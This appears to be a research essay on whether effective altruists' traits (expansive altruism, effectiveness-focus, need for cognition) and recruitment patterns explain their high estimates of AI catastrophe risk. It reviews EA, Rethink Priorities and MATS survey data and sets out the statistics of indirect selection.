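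AE Studio then predicted alignment researchers' opinions from their trait scores with a random forest, an algorithm that builds many decision trees from random parts of the data and combines their predictions. Each tree sorts people by questions such as whether their liberty score is above a certain level. The predictions were better than chance for a range of opinions. More than 60% of the researchers agreed with the statement "I currently support pausing or dramatically slowing AI development", and liberty helped the trees predict responses to it more than any other trait did.

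This result is plausible, since a pause would probably need government enforcement. But an importance score doesn't show whether people who value liberty more were more or less likely to support a pause. The sample was also small, and some trait has to rank first for any opinion. When the researchers rated how promising it is to work on controlling AI, the most important trait was their own self-control, which seems more like a coincidence than a real finding.

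Even if the link with liberty is real, it may have little to do with concern about the risk. A researcher could think AI is quite likely to kill everyone and still oppose a pause because she trusts governments even less than she trusts AI companies.

### Involvement in the movement

In the 2019 EA Survey, Rethink Priorities found that 42% of respondents had switched causes since joining. Of these, 57% had moved away from global poverty, and 54% (about 23% of all respondents) had moved towards reducing catastrophic risks or improving the long-term future. Personality probably changes too slowly to explain many of these switches, but it could still affect who switches.

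Rethink Priorities published the most recent evidence in 2025, using the 2024 survey of about 1,850 people. In *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, Ballan calls engagement with effective altruism "by far the strongest predictor" of priorities. People who described themselves as highly engaged would give 39% of the movement's resources to longtermist causes and 30% to causes that help people alive today. Less engaged people would give 30% and 46%, respectively.

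However, the analysis compared engagement only with age, gender, ethnicity, student status and the year people got involved. The EA Survey team dropped personality questions after 2018 to save space, so nobody can tell from the 2024 data whether a personality trait would have been a better predictor.

AE Studio's results seem to contradict the pattern. AE Studio described the EAs in its sample as highly engaged, but they rated global health and animal welfare as more promising than AI risk. Moss replied that in his much larger samples, people who worked for EA organizations or did other direct work put AI risk and biosecurity first.

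The most likely explanation is how AE Studio selected its sample. EAs who worked on technical alignment were not supposed to take the EA survey, which removed many of the people who care most about AI. AE Studio also donated $40 to a charity of each eligible respondent's choice, and of the 164 donations from the EA survey, 81 went to animal charities and only 17 to the Long-Term Future Fund. We can't learn much about what the average committed EA prioritizes from such a sample.

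The 2024 survey also asked about ideas, which help explain who prioritizes AI. People rated AI risk higher if they endorsed longtermism, were willing to back interventions with a low probability of a high impact, or were willing to accept greater odds of having no impact. They rated it lower if they thought EAs should defer to mainstream experts on most topics. Ballan notes that ratings of biosecurity and nuclear security had little relationship with any of these ideas. This suggests that concern for future generations isn't the main reason people prioritize AI, since it should also lead them to prioritize pandemics and nuclear war. EAs who prioritize AI may instead be more comfortable acting on an uncertain argument that many experts reject. The case for working on pandemics and nuclear war is less uncertain, because Covid and Hiroshima have already shown that they are dangerous.

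## Do any of these traits predict how likely people think an AI catastrophe is?

Nobody yet seems to know whether the traits that distinguish EAs from the public also predict how likely a person thinks an AI catastrophe is. Researchers have linked other traits, such as neuroticism and loneliness, to people's views of AI. But they mostly measured worry or general opinion, and worry is a poor guide to the probability a person would give.

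### Worry and probability

In April 2023, Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 US adults how much they worried about AI in daily life and how likely they thought AI was to cause human extinction. After adjusting the answers to match the US population, it estimated that 72% of Americans worried only a little or not at all. About 9% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. People who expected AI to do more harm than good were much more likely to worry about it. People who thought extinction was more likely also tended to worry more, but this link was weaker, perhaps because losing a job is easier to picture than the end of humanity.

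Some groups rank differently on concern about AI than on how likely they think a catastrophe is. *Attitudes towards AI* reviews earlier studies that found concern to be more common among older people and women. But older people in the Rethink Priorities poll were *less* likely to think that AI would cause extinction, so using general concern as a stand-in for probability would get the effect of age backwards. Women were more in favor of pausing AI research than men, and more negative about AI's overall effects. Yet they were more doubtful that AI would ever become more intelligent than people, and most arguments for an AI catastrophe assume that it will.

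How high a priority people give AI risk is also a poor guide to how likely they think a catastrophe is. In May 2023, many prominent AI scientists signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts the reasons given by members of the public who disagreed. Only 23.4% of them rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction. More of them said that other problems deserved priority.

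### Personality and attitudes to AI

In *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano studied which Americans are pessimistic about AI. In June 2023, they recruited 402 US residents aged 18 to 65 through Prolific. Some participants were randomly assigned to first chat for at least ten minutes with ChatGPT or one of two companion chatbots, Replika and Anima. Everyone then rated their agreement with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world" and filled in questionnaires about personality, loneliness, self-esteem, social skills and interest in technology.

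Most participants disagreed with the dark statements. Those who scored higher on neuroticism or loneliness had less favorable views of AI's large-scale impact, while those who were more agreeable, more familiar with technology, or higher in "social health" (sociability, social competence and self-esteem) had more favorable ones. *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026) gives the direction of these associations but not their size. With 402 people, any correlation above about 0.10 is statistically significant, so some of these traits may explain as little as 1% of the variance in views.

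Despite the paper's title, agreement with these statements doesn't measure how likely people think an AI catastrophe is. Someone who puts the chance of an AI takeover at 5% but lies awake thinking about it will agree that they worry about a takeover, while someone who puts it at 30% but rarely thinks about it won't.

This is a particular problem for neuroticism, which is partly a tendency to worry. People's scores on a questionnaire that asks whether they are anxious and easily upset will correlate with how much they agree with any statement that begins "I worry that". Lonely people also tend to score higher on neuroticism, so the associations for loneliness and neuroticism may be largely the same one.

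The result for agreeableness conflicts with other research. In *Nursing Students' Personality Traits and Their Attitude toward Artificial Intelligence*, agreeable students had more negative attitudes to AI. In *Personality, usage, and perceptions of AI in medical education*, agreeable medical students in China were more positive, and worried slightly less that AI would make care less humane. Perhaps agreeable people tend to speak well of most things, unless a question makes them think of someone who might get hurt. Neuroticism looks more consistent. It was associated with negative attitudes among the nursing students and with worries about data privacy among the medical students, though worrying about privacy is very different from worrying about extinction.

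*Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?* comes a little closer to the subject by measuring how far people saw ChatGPT as a danger to humanity. Extraverted women were less likely to see it that way. The researchers note that this contradicts earlier work, in which introverts had more positive attitudes. The 2018 and 2024 surveys of EAs gave conflicting results on how extraversion, neuroticism and agreeableness relate to EA membership. So even if these traits did predict how likely people think an AI catastrophe is, it would be hard to say whether they would make EAs' estimates higher or lower.

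The most recent survey of concern measured few psychological traits. *What's scaring people about AI?*, by Travis M. for the reasoning and decision-making site Clearer Thinking, reports an October 2025 study of 403 Americans who rated their concern about 16 issues. Twelve characteristics, including age, education, politics and knowledge of AI, together explained 8% of the variance in participants' average ratings. Twelve unrelated characteristics would explain about 3% by chance in a sample that size, so the true figure is probably nearer 5%.

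Women were somewhat more concerned than men, and spiritual people were slightly more concerned than others. No other characteristic had a notable effect. People were most concerned about misinformation, scams and authoritarian control, so someone with a high average score may be worried about deepfakes rather than catastrophe.

### Studies that asked for a number

A few researchers did ask for probabilities. One team surveyed 325 people about AI and the Dark Triad (narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy). To measure perceived risk from narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks, they asked about dangers that earlier research had found worried the public. To measure perceived risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI), they described scenarios from Nick Bostrom's 2014 work, in which an AI's ability to deceive people depends on its intelligence. Participants rated how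 plausible these scenarios were and estimated their probability.

Machiavellianism and psychopathy predicted perceived risk from narrow AI, even after controlling for the Big Five and for what the three dark traits have in common. For AGI, the team reported an association between perceived risk and the dark traits among participants who said they knew something about machine learning. The AGI result is the closest thing to evidence that personality predicts how likely people think an AI disaster is, but it is weak because it comes from only part of a small sample, and a result found in one subgroup is more likely to be due to chance than one that holds for everyone.

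Plausibility and probability are also different judgments. A detailed story can seem more plausible than a vague one, even though each added detail makes it less probable. An AI that deceives its makers might not cause a catastrophe, so a person could reasonably think that deception is likely and extinction is unlikely.

It's also unclear how this would support the selection argument. People high in Machiavellianism may expect machines to be manipulative too, and so give higher estimates of deception by AI. But Syropoulos and colleagues found that longtermists are less manipulative than other people, so if that explanation is right, a movement that recruited longtermists would start with lower estimates than the public's.

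*Assessing Student Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence across Engineering Education* (2025) has a larger sample. After reading a definition of P(doom), 862 engineering students rated how important it was to consider, and 664 gave their own estimate from 0 to 100. The roughly one quarter who gave no estimate may differ from those who did. Students with low and high estimates differed in socioeconomic status, but this result has little bearing on EA because the researchers did not measure moral attitudes or reflection.

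In 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Researchers who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about whether AI would cause extinction gave a median estimate of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought "little" or "very little" about it. If people who enjoy effortful thinking are more likely to think about this question, need for cognition might indirectly raise their estimates.

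But the gap does not appear in the answers to a similar question. Grace and colleagues also asked how good or bad the long-run effects would be of AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Researchers who had thought more about the subject put a median of 5% on an "extremely bad" outcome, the same as those who had thought less. They also put 15% on an "extremely good" outcome, compared with 10%. Thinking about the subject may make people more willing to expect extreme outcomes of both kinds, rather than more pessimistic. The causation could also run the other way, since researchers who already fear extinction have more reason to think about it.

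*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the AI experts who knew least about basic AI safety concepts were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Here too, the direction of causation is unclear. These experts may be unconcerned because they don't know the arguments, or they may never have read the arguments because the conclusion seemed absurd to them. In the Clearer Thinking survey, self-reported knowledge of AI did not predict concern, though only 10 of the 403 participants called themselves experts.

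*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that audience members at a Harvard event, surveyed before it began, put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 50.5% on average. The AI researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed averaged 16.2% on a very similar question, with a median of 5%. Part of the gap comes from differences in wording, a multiple-choice format, and more than two years of AI progress between the surveys. But people who choose to attend an event about AI extinction probably already differ from other people, and the survey can't show whether they differ in personality or only in their beliefs about AI.

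### Do some people rate every catastrophe as more likely?

Some people may give high estimates for AI because they give high estimates for every risk. Suppose Ines puts the chance of extinction this century at 0.01% from nuclear war and 0.1% from AI, while Omar says 1% and 10%. Both of Omar's estimates are 100 times higher than hers, but they agree that AI is ten times more dangerous than nuclear war, so their disagreement is not specific to AI. It would be if Omar had said 0.01% for nuclear war and 10% for AI.

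The distinction matters because this general tendency could itself be a personality trait. If a movement attracted people like Omar, its members would give high estimates for an AI catastrophe even if none of them had an unusual view of AI.

The best measure of such a tendency comes from Billet, White, Shariff and colleagues, who developed a 25-item questionnaire called the End of World Beliefs Scale. They tested it in six pilot studies with 2,079 people and then in a preregistered study of 1,409 Americans, as they describe in *End of world beliefs are common, diverse*. The scale has five dimensions:

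- how soon the end of the world will come
- whether humans will cause it
- whether God or another supernatural force will cause it
- how much influence the person feels they have over it
- whether it will ultimately be good or bad

In their main study, in mid-2025, Billet and colleagues surveyed people from five religious groups and people with no religion. They randomly assigned each participant to answer questions about economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological hazards. According to DW's *American apocalypse* (2026), the examples of technological hazards were artificial intelligence and disinformation. About 280 people therefore considered AI together with disinformation, so the study did not measure responses to AI alone.

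People who expected the end to come soon, or who thought humans would cause it, rated the hazards as more severe. Those who expected it soon were also more supportive of extreme action, such as spending 10% of US GDP on the problem or declaring martial law, while those who thought God would cause it were less supportive. People who expected the end to be good tolerated more risk but were also more supportive of extreme action, which Billet and colleagues could not explain. StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026) reports that these beliefs accounted for about 15% of the variance in perceived severity and 16% of the variance in risk tolerance.

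Fifteen percent is a lot for a psychological measure, equivalent to a single correlation of 0.39. Petrova (2026) reports in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* that the associations also held after controlling for neuroticism, conservatism, conspiratorial thinking and religious fundamentalism. This suggests that some people do see many different hazards as dangerous. But a severity rating combines how bad a hazard would be with how likely it is, so the study doesn't show that these people would give higher probabilities.

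"The end of the world" is also an ambiguous phrase. About a third of the sample thought the world would end in their lifetime, whereas the median American in the research by Coleman and colleagues put the chance of extinction this century at 5%. The median could be 5% even if a third of people thought extinction likely, but a more natural explanation for the gap is that many people who expect the end of the world don't expect extinction. Billet told DW that some people mean the collapse of civilization, or its transformation into something better.

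Age fits the idea of a general tendency. In a YouGov poll, 62% of Americans under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race, compared with 29% of those aged 65 or older. End-of-world beliefs also declined with age in most of the religious groups that Billet and colleagues studied. Younger people also gave higher odds of extinction from AI when Rethink Priorities asked about fixed periods of 10 and 50 years. Having longer to live can't explain that result, though it should lead more young people to expect the world to end in their lifetime even if all age groups agree about the risk in any given year.

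Forecasting tournaments allow a better test, because the same people estimate several risks numerically. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together experts on various existential risks and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions over short periods. The participants spent months estimating the chances of disasters and trying to persuade each other. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. (A catastrophe here means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.)

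The experts' median estimate for a catastrophe of any kind was about twice the superforecasters', but for an AI catastrophe it was nearly six times as high (12% versus 2.1%). *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023) likewise found that AI caused the largest disagreement and that participants barely converged. General pessimism would have raised the experts' estimates by a similar factor for every risk, so most of the gap on AI must come from something specific to AI. One possibility is that people who think AI is dangerous are more likely to become experts on its dangers.

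Individual forecasts show a hint of some people's general tendency to give low estimates across different extinction risks. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, counted how many forecasters put the risk of extinction by 2100 at exactly zero. Five of 157 did so for extinction from any cause, 7 of 163 for AI and 10 of 161 for nuclear war. To be consistent, anyone who rules out extinction from any cause must also rule it out from AI and nuclear war, so those five probably account for most of the seven zeros for AI. If zeros for AI and nuclear war were unrelated, we would expect fewer than one person to give both.

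Five people are too few to settle the matter, and their zeros may be small probabilities rounded down. The correlation between forecasters' estimates for AI and for other risks such as nuclear war would be more informative, preferably on a logarithmic scale so that a few very high answers don't dominate it. Even that would need careful interpretation, because people use numbers differently. Someone who writes 1% to mean "very unlikely" will give higher estimates for every remote risk than someone who writes 0.001%, without being any more pessimistic.

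Surveys of the public suggest that people's expectations depend more on the specific threat than on a general tendency to expect catastrophe. When Rethink Priorities asked Americans to pick the most likely cause of extinction, 42% chose nuclear war and only 4% chose AI. Democrats were far more likely than Republicans to choose climate change, and Republicans were somewhat more likely to choose AI (6% compared with 3%). Because people had to pick one cause, their answers can't show whether someone thinks every cause is likely, but they do show that politics affects which threats come to mind.

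### The missing correlation

No published study appears to report a correlation between people's numerical estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe and either need for cognition or cognitive reflection. The studies in this section also don't compare these estimates with expansive altruism, effectiveness-focus or utilitarian attitudes. There is therefore least evidence on this question for the traits that best distinguish EAs from the public.

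Known correlations don't determine the missing one between expansive altruism and the probability people give to an AI catastrophe. Expansive altruism correlates at 0.39 with concern for future generations. Suppose that this concern correlates at 0.25 with the probability estimate, about as strongly as it does with concern about pandemics. If concern for future generations were the only link between expansive altruism and the estimate, their correlation would be the product of the two, about 0.10. Without that assumption, it could be anywhere from −0.79 to 0.99. Generous people might, for example, also trust others more and expect AI companies to behave responsibly, which would lower their estimates.

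Reflection could also raise or lower estimates. People who enjoy abstract argument may be more willing to follow a long chain of reasoning to a disturbing conclusion. But they may also notice that six steps, each 70% likely given the ones before, have only about a 12% chance of all being true. If superforecasters are more reflective than most people, as their record suggests, their low estimates for AI catastrophe are slight evidence against the idea that reflection raises estimates.

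The correlation can also depend on whom researchers survey. Someone high in effectiveness-focus might devote a career to a 1% risk because the stakes are so large, while the typical American wants the chance to be about 30% before giving extinction top priority. People with less effectiveness-focus would then need higher estimates of AI risk to join the field of people acting on it. Effectiveness-focus could therefore go with lower estimates within the field even if the two were unrelated among the public, so surveying only people in the field could give a badly misleading answer.

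Studies would also need more participants than most have had so far. A study of 400 people has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.14, but it would take nearly 800 people to have the same chance of detecting one of 0.10. Noise in people's probability estimates could easily make a modest true correlation look that small.

The table collects the evidence. Its last column rates how likely each association is to be real for the outcome the researchers measured. In most rows, that outcome is not a probability estimate.

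| Trait | Outcome | Sample | Size of association | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism, loneliness | Attitudes to AI's large-scale impact | 402 US adults, June 2023 | Darker views; probably small | Moderate, but partly circular |
| Agreeableness | Same | Same | Brighter views; probably small | Low, since nursing students showed the opposite |
| Social health | Same | Same | Brighter views; probably small | Low to moderate |
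| Machiavellianism, psychopathy | Perceived risk from narrow AI | 325 people | Predicted it beyond the Big Five | Low |
| Dark Triad | Plausibility and probability of deception by AGI | Those of the 325 who said they knew about machine learning | Some association | Very low |
| End-of-world beliefs | Severity of one of five kinds of hazard | 1,409 US adults, mid-2025 | About 15% of variance | Moderate for hazards in general, low for AI |
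| Spirituality | Average concern about 16 AI issues | 403 US adults, October 2025 | Very small | Low to moderate |
| Concern for future generations | Concern about AGI | 903 people | Probably positive, size unclear | Low |
| Having thought a lot about the question (not a trait) | Probability of extinction from AI | AI researchers, 2023 | Median of 9%, against 5% | Moderate, but the cause is unclear |
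| Need for cognition, cognitive reflection | Probability of an AI catastrophe | No published study found | Unknown | None |
| Expansive altruism, effectiveness-focus, utilitarian attitudes | Probability of an AI catastrophe | Not measured in these studies | Unknown | None |

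## Does recruitment pick people with these traits, or do members acquire them after joining?

Both probably happen. People who apply for an introductory course already resemble effective altruists on some traits, and members also seem to change after they join. Nobody seems to have followed a group of people from before they first heard of the movement, so most of the evidence is indirect.

### How people arrive

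The researchers who developed the expansive altruism and effectiveness-focus scales suggested that their work could help with outreach by showing which countries, universities and subjects have the most people who would like effective altruism, and how to market the movement to them. For competitive applications, they recommended performance-based tests rather than the scales. No organization seems to have reported using the scales to decide where to recruit. The Dutch group that put them on its application form published the average scores but did not mention using scores to choose between applicants.

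In the 2024 EA Survey, 17.9% of respondents had first heard of effective altruism from someone they knew. Another 15.8% had heard of it from 80,000 Hours, which advises people on choosing careers that do a lot of good, and 12.7% from a book, article or blog post. The analysts judged that, of 1,196 written answers about how people first heard, 31% involved active outreach, such as an advertisement or a student group, 24% involved something EAs had published but weren't directly promoting, and 45% involved neither.

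Each recruitment route probably favors some traits, though this is inference. Someone who reads 80,000 Hours may already be thinking of changing career to help others, which is covered by one of the six statements on the expansive altruism scale. People who enjoy long blog posts full of abstract argument probably score high on need for cognition. Friends also tend to resemble each other, so a movement that grows through friendship can keep its average traits without screening anyone.

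In 2014, 39% of survey respondents had first heard of effective altruism through LessWrong, a forum about reasoning where people often discuss AI risk. By 2024, fewer than 10% had, while the share who had first heard of it through 80,000 Hours had grown from 3–5% to 16%. Early members may therefore have been more interested in AI risk before they joined than recent ones were. But the figures depend on who fills in the survey. When the analysts left out people who had reached the 2024 survey through 80,000 Hours, the 80,000 Hours share fell from 15.8% to 11.5%. The 2014 survey may similarly have included too many LessWrong readers.

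### What organizers look for

Student groups often introduce people to effective altruism through a discussion course called a fellowship. McCurdy and Woodside, who helped run Yale's, used to advise other groups to be selective. Then they noticed that a couple of people who had barely got in became extremely engaged. They compared applicants' scores with their later engagement, found no correlation, and tentatively advised groups with enough capacity to stop being selective.

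This doesn't mean that applicants' traits are irrelevant, because Yale could measure engagement only among the people it accepted. If scores correlate at 0.4 with later engagement among all applicants and the group accepts the top half, the correlation among those accepted falls to about 0.25, because their scores vary less. A correlation of that size would not be statistically significant in a group of 50.

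Applicants had also selected themselves before anyone scored them. ThomasW, a Yale organizer, pointed out that they had to fill in a form, do some reading, and schedule and turn up to an interview. In a similar analysis by organizers at the London School of Economics, applicants' total scores did not predict engagement either, but did predict how well they contributed to discussions.

AI safety programs can select on beliefs as well as ability. MATS, a fellowship that places about 120 people per cohort with AI safety mentors, asked the roughly 2,200 applicants to its summer 2026 cohort to rank AI risks. It scored each ranking from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched a reference ordering. The table comes from *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, an unsigned analysis apparently done in-house at MATS. "Shortlisted" means that at least one mentor or mentoring team put the applicant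 on its ranked list.

| Applicants, by ranking score | Average score | Shortlisted |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 40.5 | 3.8% |
| Second fifth | 57.9 | 5.3% |
| Middle fifth | 69.7 | 8.4% |
| Fourth fifth | 81.2 | 10.5% |
| Highest fifth | 94.8 | 15.1% |

These figures imply that shortlisted applicants averaged about 77, compared with 69 for all applicants, a gap of a little under half a standard deviation. Applicants who agreed with the reference ordering were clearly more likely to be shortlisted. But the score measures agreement about priorities, so two applicants could both put loss of control first even if one thinks it has a 1% chance of happening and the other 50%.

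Mentors may not have cared about the rankings themselves, since applicants with more experience of the field probably do better research and also know how its members rank the risks. MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* tests this among 791 finalists. When one shortlisted finalist and one who wasn't shortlisted are randomly chosen, the shortlisted one has the higher skills score about 68% of the time. Adding the ranking score raises this to about 70.5%, but the improvement could easily be due to chance.

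MATS concluded that most of the ranking score's effect comes from low scorers dropping out before the final stage, but its numbers only partly support this. The ranking score alone picks out the shortlisted person 65% of the time among all applicants and 61% among finalists, and the uncertainty ranges overlap a lot.

MATS (2026) recommends keeping the ranking question as a low-effort way to screen applicants, and the organization has considered a proposal in an internal memo to filter more strongly for commitment to AI safety. So MATS is known to look at applicants' views on AI risk. Its process may also favor altruistic or reflective people, but that is a guess, since these analyses include no measures of those traits.

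It is also hard to tell from MATS's records whether fellows become more committed during the program. Mentors rate them on "mission alignment", domain skill, research execution and AI safety knowledge, but the four ratings rise and fall together, with a single overall impression accounting for 60–70% of their variance. In MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, application information accounts for 8–34% of the variance in mentors' combined ratings, depending on the cohort.

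Recruiters may also misjudge what their community wants. AE Studio found that EAs overestimated by a factor of about 2.5 how much other EAs valued high intelligence, and underestimated how much they valued hard work and collaboration. An organizer who makes this mistake might favor intelligent applicants more than the community would want.

### Which came first?

One commenter on the two-factor study said he agreed with the items but wasn't sure he would have before getting involved in effective altruism. The researchers thought the traits probably played some part in who joined, but accepted that involvement plausibly raises scores on both scales.

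Individual stories give mixed evidence. *A taxonomy of EA origin stories* includes a first-person account of someone who was already planning to give away a large share of their income when a friend told them about the ideas. A commenter on the two-factor study had little interest in distant strangers until they saw the photograph of Alan Kurdi, the Syrian boy who drowned and washed up on a Turkish beach in 2015. They discovered effective altruism in 2021 and later changed career. The commenter's concern for distant strangers came before they joined, but it was not a fixed part of their character.

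The Dutch applicants are more informative because most had presumably had little involvement in the movement. They matched members on expansive altruism but were only halfway between the American public and members on effectiveness-focus. The simplest reading is that people are already altruistic when they arrive, and that either much of members' effectiveness-focus develops later or people with less of it leave.

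This reading calls for caution because applicants may have exaggerated their altruism. Also, 61% of applicants were women, compared with 34% of members, and American women scored about 0.4 standard deviations lower than men on effectiveness-focus. But the difference in gender mix would explain only about 0.1 points of the 0.8-point gap between applicants and members.

Initial attraction to effective altruism seems to explain only part of the trait gap between members and the public. In the American sample, the highest possible answer on agreement with effective altruism or interest in learning more was about 1.6 standard deviations above average. Interest correlated at 0.47 with expansive altruism, and agreement correlated at 0.49 with effectiveness-focus. If every future member had given the highest answer on first hearing of the movement, members should therefore score about 0.8 standard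 deviations above the public on each scale. The actual gaps, in the public's standard deviations, were about 1.1 for expansive altruism and 1.5 for effectiveness-focus.

Single questions are noisy, so the true limit is probably higher. But something else seems to widen the gaps, perhaps members influencing each other, less committed people leaving, or the keenest members being more likely to answer surveys.

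Members' priorities also change. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019*, 41% of respondents chose the long-term future and catastrophic risks when asked to pick one broad cause. About 23% of all respondents had moved towards that cause since joining. If nearly all of them still favored it, more than half of the people who put it first had changed their minds after they joined. They may have found the arguments convincing, or gone along with their friends. Ballan reports from the 2024 survey that more engaged members favor longtermist causes. This could be because involvement influenced their views, or because people who already worried about AI became the most engaged.

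### Telling selection from influence

The most direct method is to measure people before they encounter the movement and again later. Suppose the public averages 4.4 on expansive altruism, and 100 students beginning a course average 5.0. The 40 who drop out averaged 4.7 at the start. The 60 who stay averaged 5.2 at the start and 5.6 at the end.

The final gap between these students and the public is 1.2 points. Of this, 0.6 comes from who signed up, 0.2 from who stayed, and 0.4 from change during the course. A survey given only at the end could measure the total but not these three parts.

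Some of the 0.4 rise might have happened without the course, since students change a lot in a year. Applicants who narrowly missed a place can serve as a comparison group. Luck often largely decides who just gets in and who just misses out, so the two groups should be similar except for the course. If the rejected group rose by 0.1 over the same period, the course's effect would be about 0.3.

MATS already has the groups for such a comparison, because it made about 120 offers and put about 63 people on a waiting list. It could ask both groups for their risk estimates when they apply and again a year later. With groups of this size, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations, so it could miss a modest effect. Some people on the waiting list would also join similar programs, which would make the effect look smaller.

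The EA Survey could also help, because its analysts can link some people's answers across years through their accounts or email addresses. The linked answers would show whether members' views change and whether people who leave differ from those who stay, though not what traits people had before they joined. About 40% fewer people responded in 2024 than in 2022, so departures could have changed the averages considerably.

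### An evening at Harvard

The Harvard event is a useful case because the organizers asked people for a probability before and after it. In March 2026, about 180 people came to hear Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. He then talked for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard and raised counterarguments, and took audience questions for another 13.

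The organizers gave out the same anonymous survey before and after the event, and could match the answers of 89 people. Attendees chose one of seven ranges for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe outcome. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares use the midpoint of each range and report that the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

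The AI researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 gave an average estimate of 16.2%. The audience's average was already 34 points higher before anyone spoke, and about 41 points higher by the end of the evening. So the audience's high average seems to come far more from who attended than from what they heard.

But some of the 34 points come from differences in wording, answer format and date. People answering the Harvard question, for example, were asked to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised their answers.

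The survey's other main question avoids the first two problems. It used the exact wording of the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority. Before the event, 93% of the audience agreed, and afterwards 96% did. In 2023, 70% of American voters had agreed with the same sentence, as had about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The surveys are still from different years, and only four of the 89 attendees were undergraduates. But even before the event, agreement was 23 points higher in the audience than among the voters and more than 50 points higher than among the students, and it rose only three points afterwards.

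The event changed some people's minds, mostly those who knew less about the subject. One other person, who had heard nothing about the subject before, is not in the table.

| How much people had heard before | People | Estimate rose | Estimate fell | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
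| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The fall among the experts comes from two people, so it could easily be chance. The overall rise is less likely to be chance, since 29 people raised their estimates and only 6 lowered them. However, there was no control group, and nobody checked whether the change lasted. Some people may have felt they should move towards the speaker's view, even in an anonymous poll. Soares also helped write the study of his own event.

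Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If their views didn't change, the average rise across everyone who answered the first survey would be about 4.4 points instead of 6.4.

Attendees who had heard a great deal about AI risk did not arrive with significantly higher estimates than those who had heard little. If every talk or article permanently added ten points, their estimates should have been higher. Perhaps the effects fade. Or perhaps the mix of attendees hid the link between knowledge and concern that appears among the AI experts in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, because newcomers probably won't go to a lecture about AI risk unless they are already alarmed.

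The apparent selection at this event also partly reflects earlier influence, since 82% of the audience had already heard at least a moderate amount about the arguments. A person might have become worried after reading a book in January and then bought a ticket in March.

### Who changes their mind?

An earlier attempt to predict people's reactions involved 97 AI researchers whom Vael Gates interviewed for 40 to 60 minutes each in February and March 2022, before ChatGPT came out. Gates presented the arguments that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended and that they will have an incentive to avoid being shut off. Five or six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers to ask whether the interview had affected them, and 82 replied.

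Of those who replied, 51% said the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said they had done something new in their work because of it. Gates (2022), in *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, reports that neither the researchers' expectations about when human-level AI would arrive nor their sympathy with the arguments predicted these effects. The best predictor was whether they said during the interview that they had changed their mind (correlation of 0.49), but this measures nearly the same thing as the outcome.

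None of the people who later did something new had told Gates they were interested in working on alignment, so a recruiter who relied on stated interest would have missed them all.

Researchers who accepted both arguments tended to work at higher-ranked universities (a correlation of 0.37 among 67 people) and were slightly more likely to have heard of AI safety before. Gates tested many relationships without correcting for the number of tests, so some of these may be due to chance. Gates also did not measure personality or moral attitudes, and had no comparison group of researchers who weren't interviewed.

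Wilson, who argues for a mass movement on AI safety, ran a pilot in which people spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned. But asking people whether they have become more concerned invites them to say yes, and it doesn't show how concerned they were beforehand.

Introductory courses could provide better evidence because they last for weeks and already collect application forms. But their organizers don't seem to have published before-and-after measurements of risk estimates or of the traits that distinguish EAs. In one university course on AI safety, students answered an anonymous survey at the end and mostly reported that they understood the subject better and felt more confident about evaluating risks. These answers don't show whether their estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe changed.

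## How far would selection on a trait shift a group's AI risk estimates?

Selecting on a trait would probably not shift a group's estimates very far unless the trait is closely tied to them. Suppose a trait correlates at 0.2 with people's estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe, and the typical estimate in the population is 5%. The 5% of people who score highest on the trait would then have a typical estimate of roughly 9% to 12%. Nobody has measured the correlation for the traits that distinguish effective altruists, so 0.2 is only a plausible value. The rest of the calculation is better established, because it uses a method statisticians worked out more than a century ago.

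### Choosing people for one thing and changing another

A coach who picks the tallest players ends up with a heavy team, even without considering weight, because height and weight are correlated. Changing the average of one trait by selecting on another is called indirect selection. The size of the effect can be calculated in four steps, where X is the trait and Y is the AI catastrophe estimate.

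1. Measure both in standard deviations from the population average.
2. If Y rises with X in a straight line, each person's Y equals *r* × X plus a remainder, where *r* is the correlation. The remainder averages zero at every level of X.
3. Choose people by X alone, so that the group's average X is *i*. Their remainders still average zero, because nobody chose them for it.
4. The group's average Y is therefore *r* × *i*. Multiplying by the standard deviation (SD) of Y turns this back into the original units.

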